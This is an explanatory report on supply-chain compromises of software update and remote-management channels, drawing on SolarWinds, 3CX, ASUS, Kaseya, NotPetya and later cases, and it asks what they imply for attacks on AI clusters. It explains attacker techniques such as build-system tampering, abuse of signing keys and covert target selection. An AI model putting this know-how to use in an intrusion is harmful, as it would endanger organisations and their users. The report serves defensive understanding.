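# State compromises of software update and remote-management channels, and what they show about attacks on AI clusters

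## What are update and remote-management channels?

An update channel is the path by which a software vendor's new code reaches a customer's machine. It starts at the vendor's build system, the machines that turn source code into the program the vendor ships. It then runs through code signing and a distribution server to the updater, a small program on the customer's machine that fetches and installs new versions. A remote-management system is software that lets an administrator or outside contractor control many machines from one console. Machine owners give both systems broad rights, such as installing programs unattended with full privileges. An attacker who takes over either one gains those rights on every machine it serves.

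States and criminals have both compromised these channels. Much of the public evidence comes from five attacks between 2017 and 2023, known as NotPetya, ASUS, SolarWinds, Kaseya and 3CX.

Customers cannot easily block these channels, because the products depend on them. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, traces the exposure to two common features of modern software. Antivirus and IT-management products request high privileges, and customers often accept the installer's defaults. The products also communicate constantly with the vendor's network, so a path through the customer's defences already exists. They tend to be installed on every machine in a network, including the servers that control all the others.

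### The path of one update

To make a routine fix to a program that monitors office networks, a programmer edits the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a shared repository. An intruder with access to the repository could add malicious lines, but other programmers read the code and the repository keeps a history of changes.

The build system then turns the source into a working program. If an intruder makes the change at this point, the repository stays clean and a programmer who rereads the source will find nothing wrong. This happened at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion product monitors networks for large organisations. The company reported in its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, that the malicious code had come in through the build system and was absent from the source repository. Intruders also got into the Windows and macOS build systems at 3CX, which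 makes telephone software for businesses, according to the company's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*.

Next the vendor signs the file. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark showing that the file came from the holder of the vendor's key and has not changed since. The vendor's computer calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does, and encrypts it with a private key that only the vendor should have. The customer's machine decrypts the hash with the matching public key, calculates its own hash of the file it received, and compares the two. A certificate from an outside company, the certificate authority, ties the public key to the vendor's name.

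A matching signature doesn't show that the file was harmless when the vendor signed it. If an intruder slips code into the build, the vendor signs it along with everything else. *Breaking trust*, an Atlantic Council study of 115 publicly reported attacks on and weaknesses in the software supply chain, describes how attackers also get around the check by stealing or buying private keys. The most trusted certificates have sold on underground markets for as little as $1,600. Attackers rarely defeat the cryptography itself, but the makers of Flame, an espionage program that came to light in 2012, exploited a weak hash function to forge signatures.

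Attackers obtained signatures from the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS in a more ordinary way. *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, reported that tampered copies of ASUS's updater, Live Update, carried valid ASUS signatures. In a fuller analysis, Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had most likely copied the certificates or abused a machine inside ASUS that held them. It was awkward to stop trusting the two certificates because ASUS had also used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. A month after the warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

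The signed file goes to a distribution server, where customers' machines collect it. An intruder who controls only this server can swap the file, but a customer's machine will reject the replacement if it checks signatures and the intruder has no signing key. The ASUS attackers' files had valid signatures and sat on the company's official update servers. CISA points out that attackers could also withhold a security fix and then exploit the flaw it would have closed.

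The last part of the channel is the updater on the customer's machine. An intruder who controls the updater no longer needs the vendor's servers, because the updater can fetch more programs from anywhere. On selected machines, the tampered ASUS updater fetched a second program from the attackers' server.

Compromising these channels takes skill and patience, which is one reason states are behind so many of the attacks. The Atlantic Council attributed 27 of the attacks in its collection to states, and found states more likely than other attackers to hijack updates. The collection undercounts attacks because it includes only those made public, and it is skewed towards the countries that Western security firms watch.

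### Remote management, firmware and the management controller

An intruder in a remote-management system may not need to tamper with any code. Kaseya sells one such system, VSA, which is used to install patches, manage backups and antivirus software, and repair machines remotely, according to Security Magazine's *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack* (2021). Many of its users are managed service providers, contractors who run computers for smaller firms, so one console can reach the machines of many unrelated companies. In July 2021 attackers used previously unknown flaws to bypass VSA's login, then used the product's standard functions to push out ransomware. In an incident report quoted by TechTarget, Kaseya said it had found no evidence that anyone had modified VSA's code. Because the software was genuine, checking VSA's own signature would not have revealed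 the attack.

Firmware is software that is stored in a hardware component's own memory chip and runs below the operating system. Disk drives, network cards and main boards all have it. Security programs mostly run on top of the operating system and have limited ability to inspect what runs below it. The Atlantic Council adds that firmware is hard to patch and that some of it was designed without any signature check. Ordinary update channels can install firmware. ASUS Live Update installed new versions of the firmware that starts the computer, as well as drivers and applications, so an attacker who controlled the updater could, in principle, have gained access below the operating system.

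A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main board. It runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps working when the server is shut down, according to guidance from the US signals intelligence agency (NSA, 2023). Administrators use it to restart a server, open its console and read its logs (iTnews, *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*), and with the right software they can manage large numbers of servers this way. An intruder who controls the BMC gets the same powers. NSA warns that intruders could disable a server's security features, alter data on any attached disk, or spread implants (malicious code that gives its owner lasting access or control) across the network. Owners often neglect obvious precautions, such as updating the firmware and putting the controllers on a separate network, CISA (2023) noted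 in announcing the same guidance. By then, researchers had already found an implant, iLOBleed, in the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers.

### Reach, detectability and collateral damage

Three measures make such different attacks comparable. One is reach, the number and kind of machines a compromised channel can affect. Kind can matter more than number. For example, a hundred servers that run a power grid may be worth more to an attacker than ten thousand office laptops.

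Detectability is how likely defenders are to notice the compromise, and how soon. The usual measure is dwell time, the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery, which can be calculated only for attacks that somebody eventually found. The US standards agency NIST, quoted in ITPro's *Software supply chain attacks are rife*, calls attacks through trusted channels stealthy because they use legitimate routes such as updates. The ASUS attackers also wrote their code to run without doing anything noticeable on machines they had not chosen. Kaspersky judged that this made the code's odd behaviour almost impossible to discover on those machines.

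Collateral damage is harm to machines and organisations that the attacker did not mean to hit, or had no need to hit. NotPetya, a wiper (malware designed to destroy data) that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program, reached a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The group lost the use of its most important systems, including those for radiology and surgery, for about a week, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Espionage can also harm bystanders, even if it breaks nothing. In *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the White House complained that the mostly private-sector victims of the SolarWinds attack had to bear unusually high cleanup costs.

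Reach is the easiest of the three to overstate, because several accurate numbers can describe the same attack and the largest attracts the most attention. Each number counts a subset of the one before: machines that use the product, machines that received tampered code, machines on which that code acted, and machines that the attackers exploited further. The last step is called follow-on intrusion, in which attackers choose a machine from the many that received the code and hack it further.

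The published figures for SolarWinds count customers rather than machines. The company had over 300,000 customers, of whom about 33,000 were active users of Orion, and it believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed a tampered version. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported that the attackers went on to exploit at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is less than 1% of the customers that may have installed the code. CISA reported that the attackers reached a few of their victims by other routes.

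The ASUS case shows more clearly how attackers select targets from the many machines they reach. More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's products had installed the tampered updater, and Kaspersky estimated that the worldwide total might exceed a million. The code checked the hardware addresses of each machine's network adapters against a list of targets and downloaded a second program only if it found a match. Researchers recovered just over 600 of the targeted addresses.

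The 3CX attack also narrowed to a few targets. The company had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, but only a subset were affected, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*. Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) reported that Kaspersky's researchers saw the attackers pursue only a handful of cryptocurrency firms.

The Kaseya attack also hit only a small share of its potential victims, mainly because it came through VSA servers that customers ran on their own premises and because Kaseya reacted quickly, rather than through the attackers' restraint. Kaseya believed that 800 to 1,500 businesses suffered, out of an estimated 800,000 to 1,000,000 that its software served, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Kaseya (2021) says that it learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. and acted within an hour, shutting down the servers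 it hosted and telling customers to switch off theirs. The attack still disrupted businesses in at least 17 countries, and it closed most of the 800 shops of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop for a weekend because the tills had stopped working.

NotPetya does not fit the funnel. It spread well beyond Ukraine, and the harm widened below the second level instead of narrowing.

So a small number at the bottom level can mean that the attackers chose few targets, that defenders responded quickly, or that the flaw reached only some customers. The upper levels matter more for judging sabotage than for judging espionage. A spy has good reason to leave most machines alone, since every extra intrusion risks discovery, but someone who wants to destroy data could use the same access on all of them at once. In the SolarWinds case, for example, the White House said that the attackers had gained the ability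 to "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 systems.

### Who was behind the five attacks

REvil, a criminal ransomware group, carried out the Kaseya attack for money. A US court later sentenced one of its members to 13 years and seven months in prison for more than 2,500 attacks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. The case belongs with the others because a government that found a similar flaw could distribute a wiper the same way.

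Confidence about the other four varies and can change. American officials at first called the SolarWinds attack "likely of Russian origin". By April 2021 they had high confidence in naming the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). Russia denies involvement. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* states with high confidence that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. An earlier British statement, reproduced in WiredGov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), says that the malware posed as ransomware but served mainly to disrupt. American prosecutors have charged six GRU officers, but the charges have not been proven.

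Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the 3CX attack, has high confidence in a North Korean link but only moderate confidence in a tie to a group that steals for profit, according to Digital Watch's *3CX software supply chain attack was caused by another supply chain attack*. The ASUS attribution is the weakest of the five. Kaspersky's research director told Business Today (*Operation ShadowHammer*, 2019) that the attack was "probably related" to a hacking group known as BARIUM, and that the attackers' final goal was unclear.

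| Case | Date | Channel | Attacker | Purpose | Confidence of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Updates to Ukrainian tax accounting software | GRU (Russian military intelligence) | Disruption | High (UK government); US charges untested in court |
| ASUS | June to November 2018 | ASUS Live Update, with valid signatures | Probably linked to BARIUM | Unknown; aimed at several hundred chosen machines | Tentative (Kaspersky) |
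| SolarWinds | Tampered updates March to June 2020; discovered December 2020 | Build system of the Orion product | SVR (Russian foreign intelligence) | Espionage | High (White House); Russia denies it |
| Kaseya | July 2021 | VSA remote-management system | REvil (criminal group) | Ransom | High; a member is in prison (US Department of Justice) |
| 3CX | March 2023 | Build systems of the desktop telephone program | Group with a North Korean link | Probably theft; MITRE also lists defence targets | High for North Korea, moderate for the profit motive (Mandiant, in Digital Watch) |

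Strategists have begun to ask what the same methods would do to an AI cluster, which is a group of thousands of accelerator chips on one fast network, used to train or run AI models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states may deter rivals from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, including covert operations that degrade training runs. Clusters also run on software and firmware that somebody has to update and manage remotely, and the five attacks are some of the best public evidence of what an intruder can do with that access.

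## How were SolarWinds and 3CX compromised?

Intruders reached the build systems at SolarWinds and 3CX in very different ways. The SolarWinds intruders spent more than a year in the company's network before the first tampered update went out, and they wrote a tool specifically for its build system. The 3CX intruders got in because an employee had installed an obsolete trading program on a personal computer.

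### Inside SolarWinds

Intruders had access to SolarWinds' network by January 2019. Five months after the attack came to light, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been in its email and development systems for at least nine months before October 2019. The company had earlier dated the first compromise of its development systems to 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

It is less certain how the intruders got into SolarWinds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator, sued SolarWinds over what the company had told investors about its security. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the intruders came in through the company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect remotely, using an administrator's account and a device that the company did not manage. According to the complaint, a network engineer had pointed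 out this gap in June 2018, and warned that August that someone on such a device "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". In January 2020 a manager noted that the engineer's proposal had made no progress. No trial tested the SEC's account, and the agency announced in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was dropping the case for good.

SolarWinds never settled on one explanation for the breach. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, leaving three possibilities: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. This is compatible with the SEC's account of a VPN login, since the attackers could have obtained the password by guessing it or by tricking an employee.

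Once inside, the intruders moved between the company's development areas, changed access privileges and disabled antivirus software, according to the Insurance Journal (2023) summary of the lawsuit. SolarWinds also found that the intruders had opened staff email accounts and gathered files that probably contained source code. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert their own code into a build of Orion. The test succeeded, and about five months later they used the method on customers.

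The attackers used a tool called SUNSPOT to insert their code into Orion. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, dates the recovered copy to 20 February 2020 in its analysis, *SUNSPOT*. The tool ran in the background on a build server and checked every second whether the server was building Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with an altered copy, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. The finished program contained a backdoor (a hidden way in for the attackers) that investigators named SUNBURST.

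The attackers put much of their effort into keeping the build from failing, because SolarWinds' developers would have investigated a failed build. SUNSPOT replaced the original file only if it exactly matched the version the attackers had prepared for. They also wrote the altered code to avoid triggering build warnings, and gave themselves a way to stop the tool without leaving a file half changed. CrowdStrike concluded that they understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote any of this. They probably learned it during their months of earlier access.

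SolarWinds released the tampered versions of Orion between March and June 2020. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) locates the backdoor in a component with a valid digital signature. The backdoor stayed dormant at first, then contacted outside servers using the same protocol as ordinary web traffic.

Few customers were checking for compromised updates. In *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, D'Souza (2021) told Congress on behalf of its audit office that only three of 23 civilian agencies had full procedures for detecting compromised products before deploying them. Even a careful agency would have struggled to detect the compromise, because the file came from the right server with the right signature, and a short trial in a test network might have ended before the code did anything.

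### From 18,000 customers to about 100

The figures for SolarWinds look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counts.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,000 | Customers that downloaded a tampered version | SolarWinds |
| More than 16,000 | Computer systems that the attackers could have spied on or disrupted | The White House |
| 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | Organisations that US officials knew the attackers had compromised | White House briefing, February 2021 |
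| Fewer than 100 | Customers whose servers communicated with the attackers | SolarWinds |

The 18,000 figure comes from SolarWinds' download records, and the company complained that journalists had mistaken it for the number of customers hacked. The SEC, which was trying to show the extent of the damage, alleged "more than 18,000". Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Most of the servers that could reach the internet never communicated with the attackers' control server, as far as SolarWinds could tell.

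SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. It based this estimate on a sample of DNS data, the records that computers leave when they look up an internet address.

The official count is broader than SolarWinds's. Anne Neuberger, who was coordinating the government's response, presented it at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). It covers the compromises known by February 2021, and she warned that investigators might find more. It may include victims that never received the tampered update, because the attackers also used routes other than Orion. SolarWinds counted only its own customers whom the attackers reached through SUNBURST. The company also had a commercial interest in a low number, but the two counts are close enough that it matters little which is right.

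The nine agencies and 100 companies were about 0.6% of the 18,000 customers. SolarWinds' own upper limit of 100 gives about 0.56%. Both percentages are rough.

The attackers chose their few victims with some care. Neuberger said that several of the nine agencies were of high interest to a foreign intelligence service. Many of the companies were technology firms, including some whose products could be used to launch further intrusions. The attackers focused on the identity systems inside these networks, which control who can log in and what they can access. Neuberger called these systems the hardest part of a network to clean up. An intruder who can create valid logins no longer needs the tampered update, so removing Orion would not necessarily have removed the attackers.

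Servers without an internet connection escaped because the attackers wanted to send instructions to their backdoor and get information back. A saboteur might not need to do either, because code written to destroy data on a set date would also run on a server that had received the update but had no internet connection.

### The route into 3CX

X_TRADER was a program that banks and their clients used to trade futures. Its maker, Trading Technologies, told customers in September 2018 that it would retire the program and did so in April 2020. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* reports that intruders broke into Trading Technologies in 2021 and that November signed a tampered copy of X_TRADER with the company's own certificate. The copy stayed on the company's website until August 2022.

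Nobody has established how the hackers signed the tampered program. They may have used the company's build system, but the company had switched off everything that ran the program and had no servers left to inspect, a spokesperson told Zero Day (*Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*). In February 2022, Google's threat researchers reported that North Korean hackers had planted malicious code on the same website to infect visitors, but the researchers apparently did not notice that the site was also offering the tampered program.

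Trading Technologies counted 97 people who downloaded the program. In 2022, a 3CX employee installed it on a personal computer. The malware inside gave the attackers full control of that computer, and they stole the employee's work login. 3CX reported that the attackers used the login to enter its network through the VPN, and that the earliest trace of them there dates from two days after the personal computer was infected. According to Zero Day, the login had administrator rights. The attackers collected more passwords and moved from machine to machine until they reached the Windows and macOS build systems.

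Customers began downloading the tampered telephone program in March 2023. It had the digital signatures expected from 3CX and could arrive in a new installation or through an official update, as Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* explained. It could then fetch a small program that sent system details and browser history to the attackers, who could choose which victims to pursue further.

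The 3CX attackers selected very few of the infected machines for further attack. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* reported infections worldwide, with the most in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France. But its researchers found Gopuram, a much more capable backdoor that let the attackers handle files and start programs, on fewer than ten machines. They noted that the attackers had a specific interest in cryptocurrency companies, and MITRE also lists defence as a targeted sector. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency before security firms exposed them.

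The figures for 3CX, unlike those for SolarWinds, do not allow a reliable estimate of what percentage of its 600,000 customers these few victims represent. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said that the firm did not know how many customers had downloaded the tampered program. Kaspersky counted machines rather than customers, and only those that its own products could see, so dividing its figure by 3CX's whole customer list would produce a very small percentage with little meaning.

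### One compromise leading to another

Mandiant said that it had never before found concrete evidence of one software supply-chain attack leading to another. It called this a "cascading software supply chain compromise", according to Digital Watch. The attackers used a program that 97 people had downloaded to reach a company with 600,000 customers, because one of the people who installed it had a login there.

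Trading Technologies rejected the description. Its spokesperson told Zero Day that the company was not a supplier of 3CX and had no relationship with it. The spokesperson said that the company had retired X_TRADER about two years before the download, that using the program required an account, and that the company could think of no reason why anyone at 3CX would want it. The company also said it had not yet had time to verify Mandiant's findings.

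The objection is partly right, because 3CX had not bought X_TRADER and no update channel carried the program into its network. If a supply chain includes only the products that a company knowingly depends on, only the attack on 3CX's own customers qualifies. But the case is more worrying for defenders because a review of 3CX's suppliers would not have turned up Trading Technologies. The attackers needed only a program with a trusted signature on a real vendor's website and an employee whose personal computer held work credentials.

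Luck probably played a large part. A retired program for professional futures traders would be a strange way to target a telephone software company, and it seems more likely that the attackers looked through whoever had installed it and recognised the company's value. The other known victims fit that explanation. The security company Symantec found the tampered X_TRADER at two energy organisations, one in the United States and one in Europe, and at two organisations involved in financial trading. It could not tell whether the attackers had done anything at any of the four.

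A state that compromises one vendor can therefore gain access to others it had not planned to attack. The technology firms among the SolarWinds victims offered the same opportunity, which Neuberger gave as a reason to treat the campaign as more than a single case of espionage. A later attack hit JumpCloud, whose software agent runs on its customers' machines. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandiant grouped that attack with 3CX as examples of hackers breaking into service providers to reach their customers.

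### The evidence against Russia and North Korea

The United States based its accusation against the SVR on an intelligence assessment, and the White House did not publish the intelligence that made officials more confident between January and April 2021. The British government supported the finding. The European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. These allied statements add political weight, but they may be based on the same intelligence.

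Private investigators were slower to attribute the attack. CrowdStrike declined to link the tools to any known group in its early analysis. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), from the security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, first used a neutral label for the attackers. A May 2022 update to it attributes the activity to APT29, a group that the US government identifies with the SVR. The update gives the official accusation some support from outside government, but it is only two sentences long and gives no reasons.

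For 3CX, more of the reasoning is public. Kaspersky attributed the attack to Lazarus, the usual name for a group of North Korean state hackers, with medium to high confidence, and it published its grounds:

- In 2020 its researchers had found Gopuram at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia, on the same machines as a backdoor called AppleJeus, which analysts attribute to Lazarus.
- Gopuram's victims were cryptocurrency companies, which Lazarus is known to pursue.
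- A malicious file that shared distinctive loading code with the 3CX malware contacted a server from an earlier AppleJeus campaign.
- Another malicious file contacted an internet domain that several researchers had tied to Lazarus, and Kaspersky found Gopuram's main module inside a program with the same name as one that this file used.

These clues are stronger evidence together than any one is alone. The choice of victims is weak evidence because many thieves target cryptocurrency, and so is the loading code, which Kaspersky itself noted was derived from an open-source program that other hackers had used. The clues are also not fully independent, because most of them depend on earlier analysts having been right about AppleJeus or Lazarus. But Mandiant attributed the attack to the same country after its own investigation inside 3CX, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

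### What a build compromise is worth to a state, and what it costs

A state that controls a vendor's build system can add malicious code to an update and let the vendor distribute it. The attackers don't have to break into each network, and they can wait to see who installed the update before choosing their victims.

This method mainly requires time. The SolarWinds intruders took about 14 months to get from their earliest confirmed access to the first tampered release. At 3CX the same period was at most 15 months and possibly as little as four, since MITRE dates the start of the campaign to November 2022. Neither estimate includes preparation before the break-in or, for 3CX, the earlier tampering with X_TRADER. A government that wanted to use this method in a crisis would have to start well beforehand.

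The attacks differed more in the skill they required. The SolarWinds attackers wrote SUNSPOT for a single build process and apparently rehearsed on the real system. They ran the operation from inside the United States, where American intelligence agencies largely cannot see into private networks, as Neuberger acknowledged. The 3CX attackers relied partly on publicly available tools, according to MITRE, and security firms caught them within weeks of the first tampered release. Their success suggests that a less skilled but still capable team can also reach a build system, though it may not stay hidden for long.

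Even skilled attackers face limits when they compromise a vendor. They can reach only that vendor's customers, so to get into a particular data centre they must find a vendor whose product runs there. Their access may also cover only one product. SolarWinds found SUNBURST in none of its more than 70 other products, even though the intruders seem to have taken source code for some of them. Each customer that installs the tampered version also makes discovery more likely, and once someone notices it, the vendor can warn all of them at once.

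Both companies have since tried to make such attacks harder. 3CX planned a separate, isolated build system with round-the-clock monitoring and closer analysis of its code, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SolarWinds went further and began to build its software in three separate environments with different logins, then compare the results. An intruder would now have to make the same change in all three builds to avoid a mismatch. The comparison is a good defense against SUNSPOT, but it would not catch malicious code already in the source when the builds began.

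## Can an update attack be confined to chosen targets?

The SolarWinds and 3CX attackers sent tampered code to every customer who installed the update, and chose their targets afterwards. Other attackers have been more selective, and some chose their targets before any machine received their code. Selection limited serious intrusions to few machines, but people of no interest to the attackers still had to check and clean their computers.

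### ASUS: a target list inside the update

In 2018, attackers distributed tampered copies of ASUS Live Update that fetched further code only on machines the attackers had chosen. Each copy contained a table that identified the targets by MAC address, a network adapter's identifying number, which is usually unique. On a machine that was not in the table, the program wrote a small file containing dates a week ahead and did nothing further.

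The attackers stored the addresses as hashes, presumably to hide the list. But Kaspersky cracked all of the 600 or more hashes it found and gave the list to ASUS in March 2019. It also published a tool that let owners check whether their computer was on the list. If an attacker puts a target list inside an update, anyone who finds a copy and takes the time to decode the list can read it.

Kaspersky first reported more than 200 tampered files, then counted 230 in a fuller analysis. It found 14 different tables in these files, the shortest with eight entries and the longest with 307, though some entries appeared in every table. CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, concluded in *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) that the attackers either knew their targets beforehand or built up the list quickly during the operation.

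The 600 addresses may represent fewer than 600 targeted computers, because some tables listed pairs of addresses that belonged to the same machine. The true number could also be higher, since other tampered files with other tables may never have been found. A few of the addresses were not unique. One belonged to a virtual adapter that a certain version of VMware, a program for running one computer inside another, creates with the same address for every user. Another belonged to a Huawei USB modem and seems to have been the same on every modem of that model.

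Estimates of how many computers received the tampered updater range from thousands to over a million. The lowest is Symantec's count, which the security company ISSP reported in *Operation ShadowHammer*.

| Computers | What the figure counts | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13,000 | Machines on which Symantec found the malware | Symantec's own detections, in ISSP |
| More than 57,000 | Kaspersky users who installed the tampered updater | Kaspersky's own detections |
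| About 500,000 | Windows computers that received it from ASUS's server | An estimate that CERT-EU credits to "researchers", with no method |
| Over a million | Users possibly affected worldwide | An estimate by Kaspersky, with no method |

Few people run two antivirus products at once, so the two sets of detections probably overlap little, and about 70,000 is a reasonable minimum. The larger figures are plausible because Live Update came installed on most ASUS computers, but they are little more than informed guesses. Kaspersky said it could not calculate a total from its own data, and in its later analysis it called the total unknown. The attackers listed roughly one address for every 800 machines that received the file if half a million did, or one for every 1,700 if a million did.

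Nobody has publicly identified the targets or shown what the attackers did to them. Kaspersky's tentative link to BARIUM depends on evidence connecting the operation to ShadowPad, a backdoor that attackers hid in another company's software in 2017. In court documents, Microsoft had named BARIUM as the group behind ShadowPad.

### Notepad++: a different answer for chosen users

Notepad++ is a Windows text editor that many programmers use. Its updater gets the address of the latest version from the project's website, then downloads the file from that address. In 2025, attackers broke into a server at the company that hosted the website and gave certain users the address of a malicious file, while everyone else got the real one.

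Older versions of the updater did not properly check that the file they downloaded was genuine, so the attackers didn't need to touch the source code, the build system or a signing key. According to the developer's statement, which the French academic security team CERT-Renater relayed in *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), version 8.8.9 began checking the installer's signature and certificate. The project also began signing the website's response to the updater. These checks should stop anyone who controls only the web server, but they would not have stopped the ASUS attackers, whose files had valid signatures.

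It is unclear how the attackers recognised the users they wanted. AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* explains that a compromised server could return the malicious answer only to requests from certain ranges of network addresses, such as a particular organisation's. This method is plausible, but investigators have not shown that the attackers used it. Researchers could not recover a target list from victims' machines, as they had in the ASUS case, because the selection took place on a server.

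The known victims were few. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes attacks on about a dozen machines, belonging to:

- individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia
- a government organisation in the Philippines
- a financial organisation in El Salvador
- an IT service provider in Vietnam.

These are only the victims that Kaspersky's products could detect. Miller (2026) reported in *Cyber Intel Brief* that another research team, Unit 42, had since found targets across a much wider area and previously unknown attack servers. A dozen is therefore a minimum, though nothing suggests that the attackers sent the malicious file to most users.

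The end date is also uncertain. Hostinger, the hosting company, says the intruders lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, during routine maintenance. The intruders kept stolen login details for an internal service until 2 December, which could have let them keep redirecting users. A security expert working with the developer thought the attack had stopped on 10 November. The developer chose the longest estimate, June to 2 December.

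Several researchers told the developer that the attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, partly because they chose so few victims. *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a group that Rapid7 describes as aligned with the Chinese state. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* (2026) made the same attribution with moderate to high confidence, but it drew heavily on already published work, so its agreement is not much of an independent check.

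### AOMEI: a different answer for a few minutes

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. It regularly fetches two settings files from AOMEI's servers, one controlling downloads and the other pop-up promotions. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered these files for five to ten minutes and then restored the originals. Only the copies of Backupper that checked in during those minutes downloaded and ran a backdoor.

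*Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that investigators confirmed three windows of tampering, which lasted ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. These total 21 minutes, though the investigators thought they had probably missed others. In *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), Google said it had never before seen a software supply-chain attack with such short windows.

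As with Notepad++, the attackers exploited weak checking. Backupper did not verify who had written the settings files. It compared the download with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, but it read the checksum from the same unsigned settings file that named the download, so anyone who could change that file could name a different download and supply a matching checksum.

Researchers disagree about whether the attack was targeted. Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026), of ManageEngine, the security company that first detected the attack, call the bursts "highly targeted" in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*. Google describes the choice of victims as opportunistic, which fits the evidence better. ManageEngine's first two detections, both on 28 May, were at organisations in different countries with no shared systems, administrators or suppliers. Google found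 victims in 11 countries, in fields as different as telecommunications and higher education. These victims seem more likely to have been organisations whose machines happened to check for updates during the bursts, though an attacker who knew exactly when one organisation's machines checked could time a burst to catch them.

Serving a malicious update for only a short time limits the number of victims, but it doesn't let the attacker choose them. If every copy of a program checked for updates once a day at a random time, for example, a ten-minute window would catch about 0.7% of them. The main benefit to the attacker is secrecy, since anyone who inspects the server afterwards will find the genuine files.

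The attackers may have chosen among the infected machines later. *Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that investigators found another hacking tool from later stages of the campaign. According to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026), ManageEngine found that the malware stopped if a computer appeared to be in China, if it could not determine the computer's location, or if certain security products were present. ManageEngine warned against treating the exclusion of China as a clue to the attackers' nationality, because they could have added it to mislead investigators. Google tracks the attackers as UNC7017 and has not linked them to any country or known group.

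### Infecting widely and choosing later, or standing in the way

In 2017, attackers put malware into an update of CCleaner, a program that removes unneeded files from Windows computers. The update infected millions of machines, but the attackers installed a second backdoor on only some of them, according to ISSP. SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users* noted the similarity to the ASUS attack, which also targeted only a small number of users.

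A 2026 attack on DAEMON Tools, a program that lets a computer treat a file as a disc, followed the same pattern. Kaspersky found affected machines in more than 100 countries but further malware on only about a dozen, which belonged to retail, scientific, government and manufacturing organisations. The first program collected information about each machine. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* reports that Kaspersky's researchers were highly confident the attackers used this information to choose their next targets. Chinese text in the malware suggests a Chinese-speaking author, but the researchers named no group and could not say whether the attackers were after secrets or money, according to The Hacker News (2026).

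Attackers need little advance knowledge for this approach, because they can learn about the machines once they are inside. But it affects more bystanders than the ASUS method. The ASUS program contacted the attackers only if it found a match, whereas the DAEMON Tools malware gathered information from machines before the attackers had chosen which ones to target.

Attackers can also intercept the victim's traffic without compromising the vendor. The espionage program Flame did this inside local networks. An infected computer posed as a source of Windows updates and offered other computers on its network a file with a forged Microsoft signature. Because the method did not involve Microsoft's real update servers, it could reach only machines on the same local network as one the attackers already controlled.

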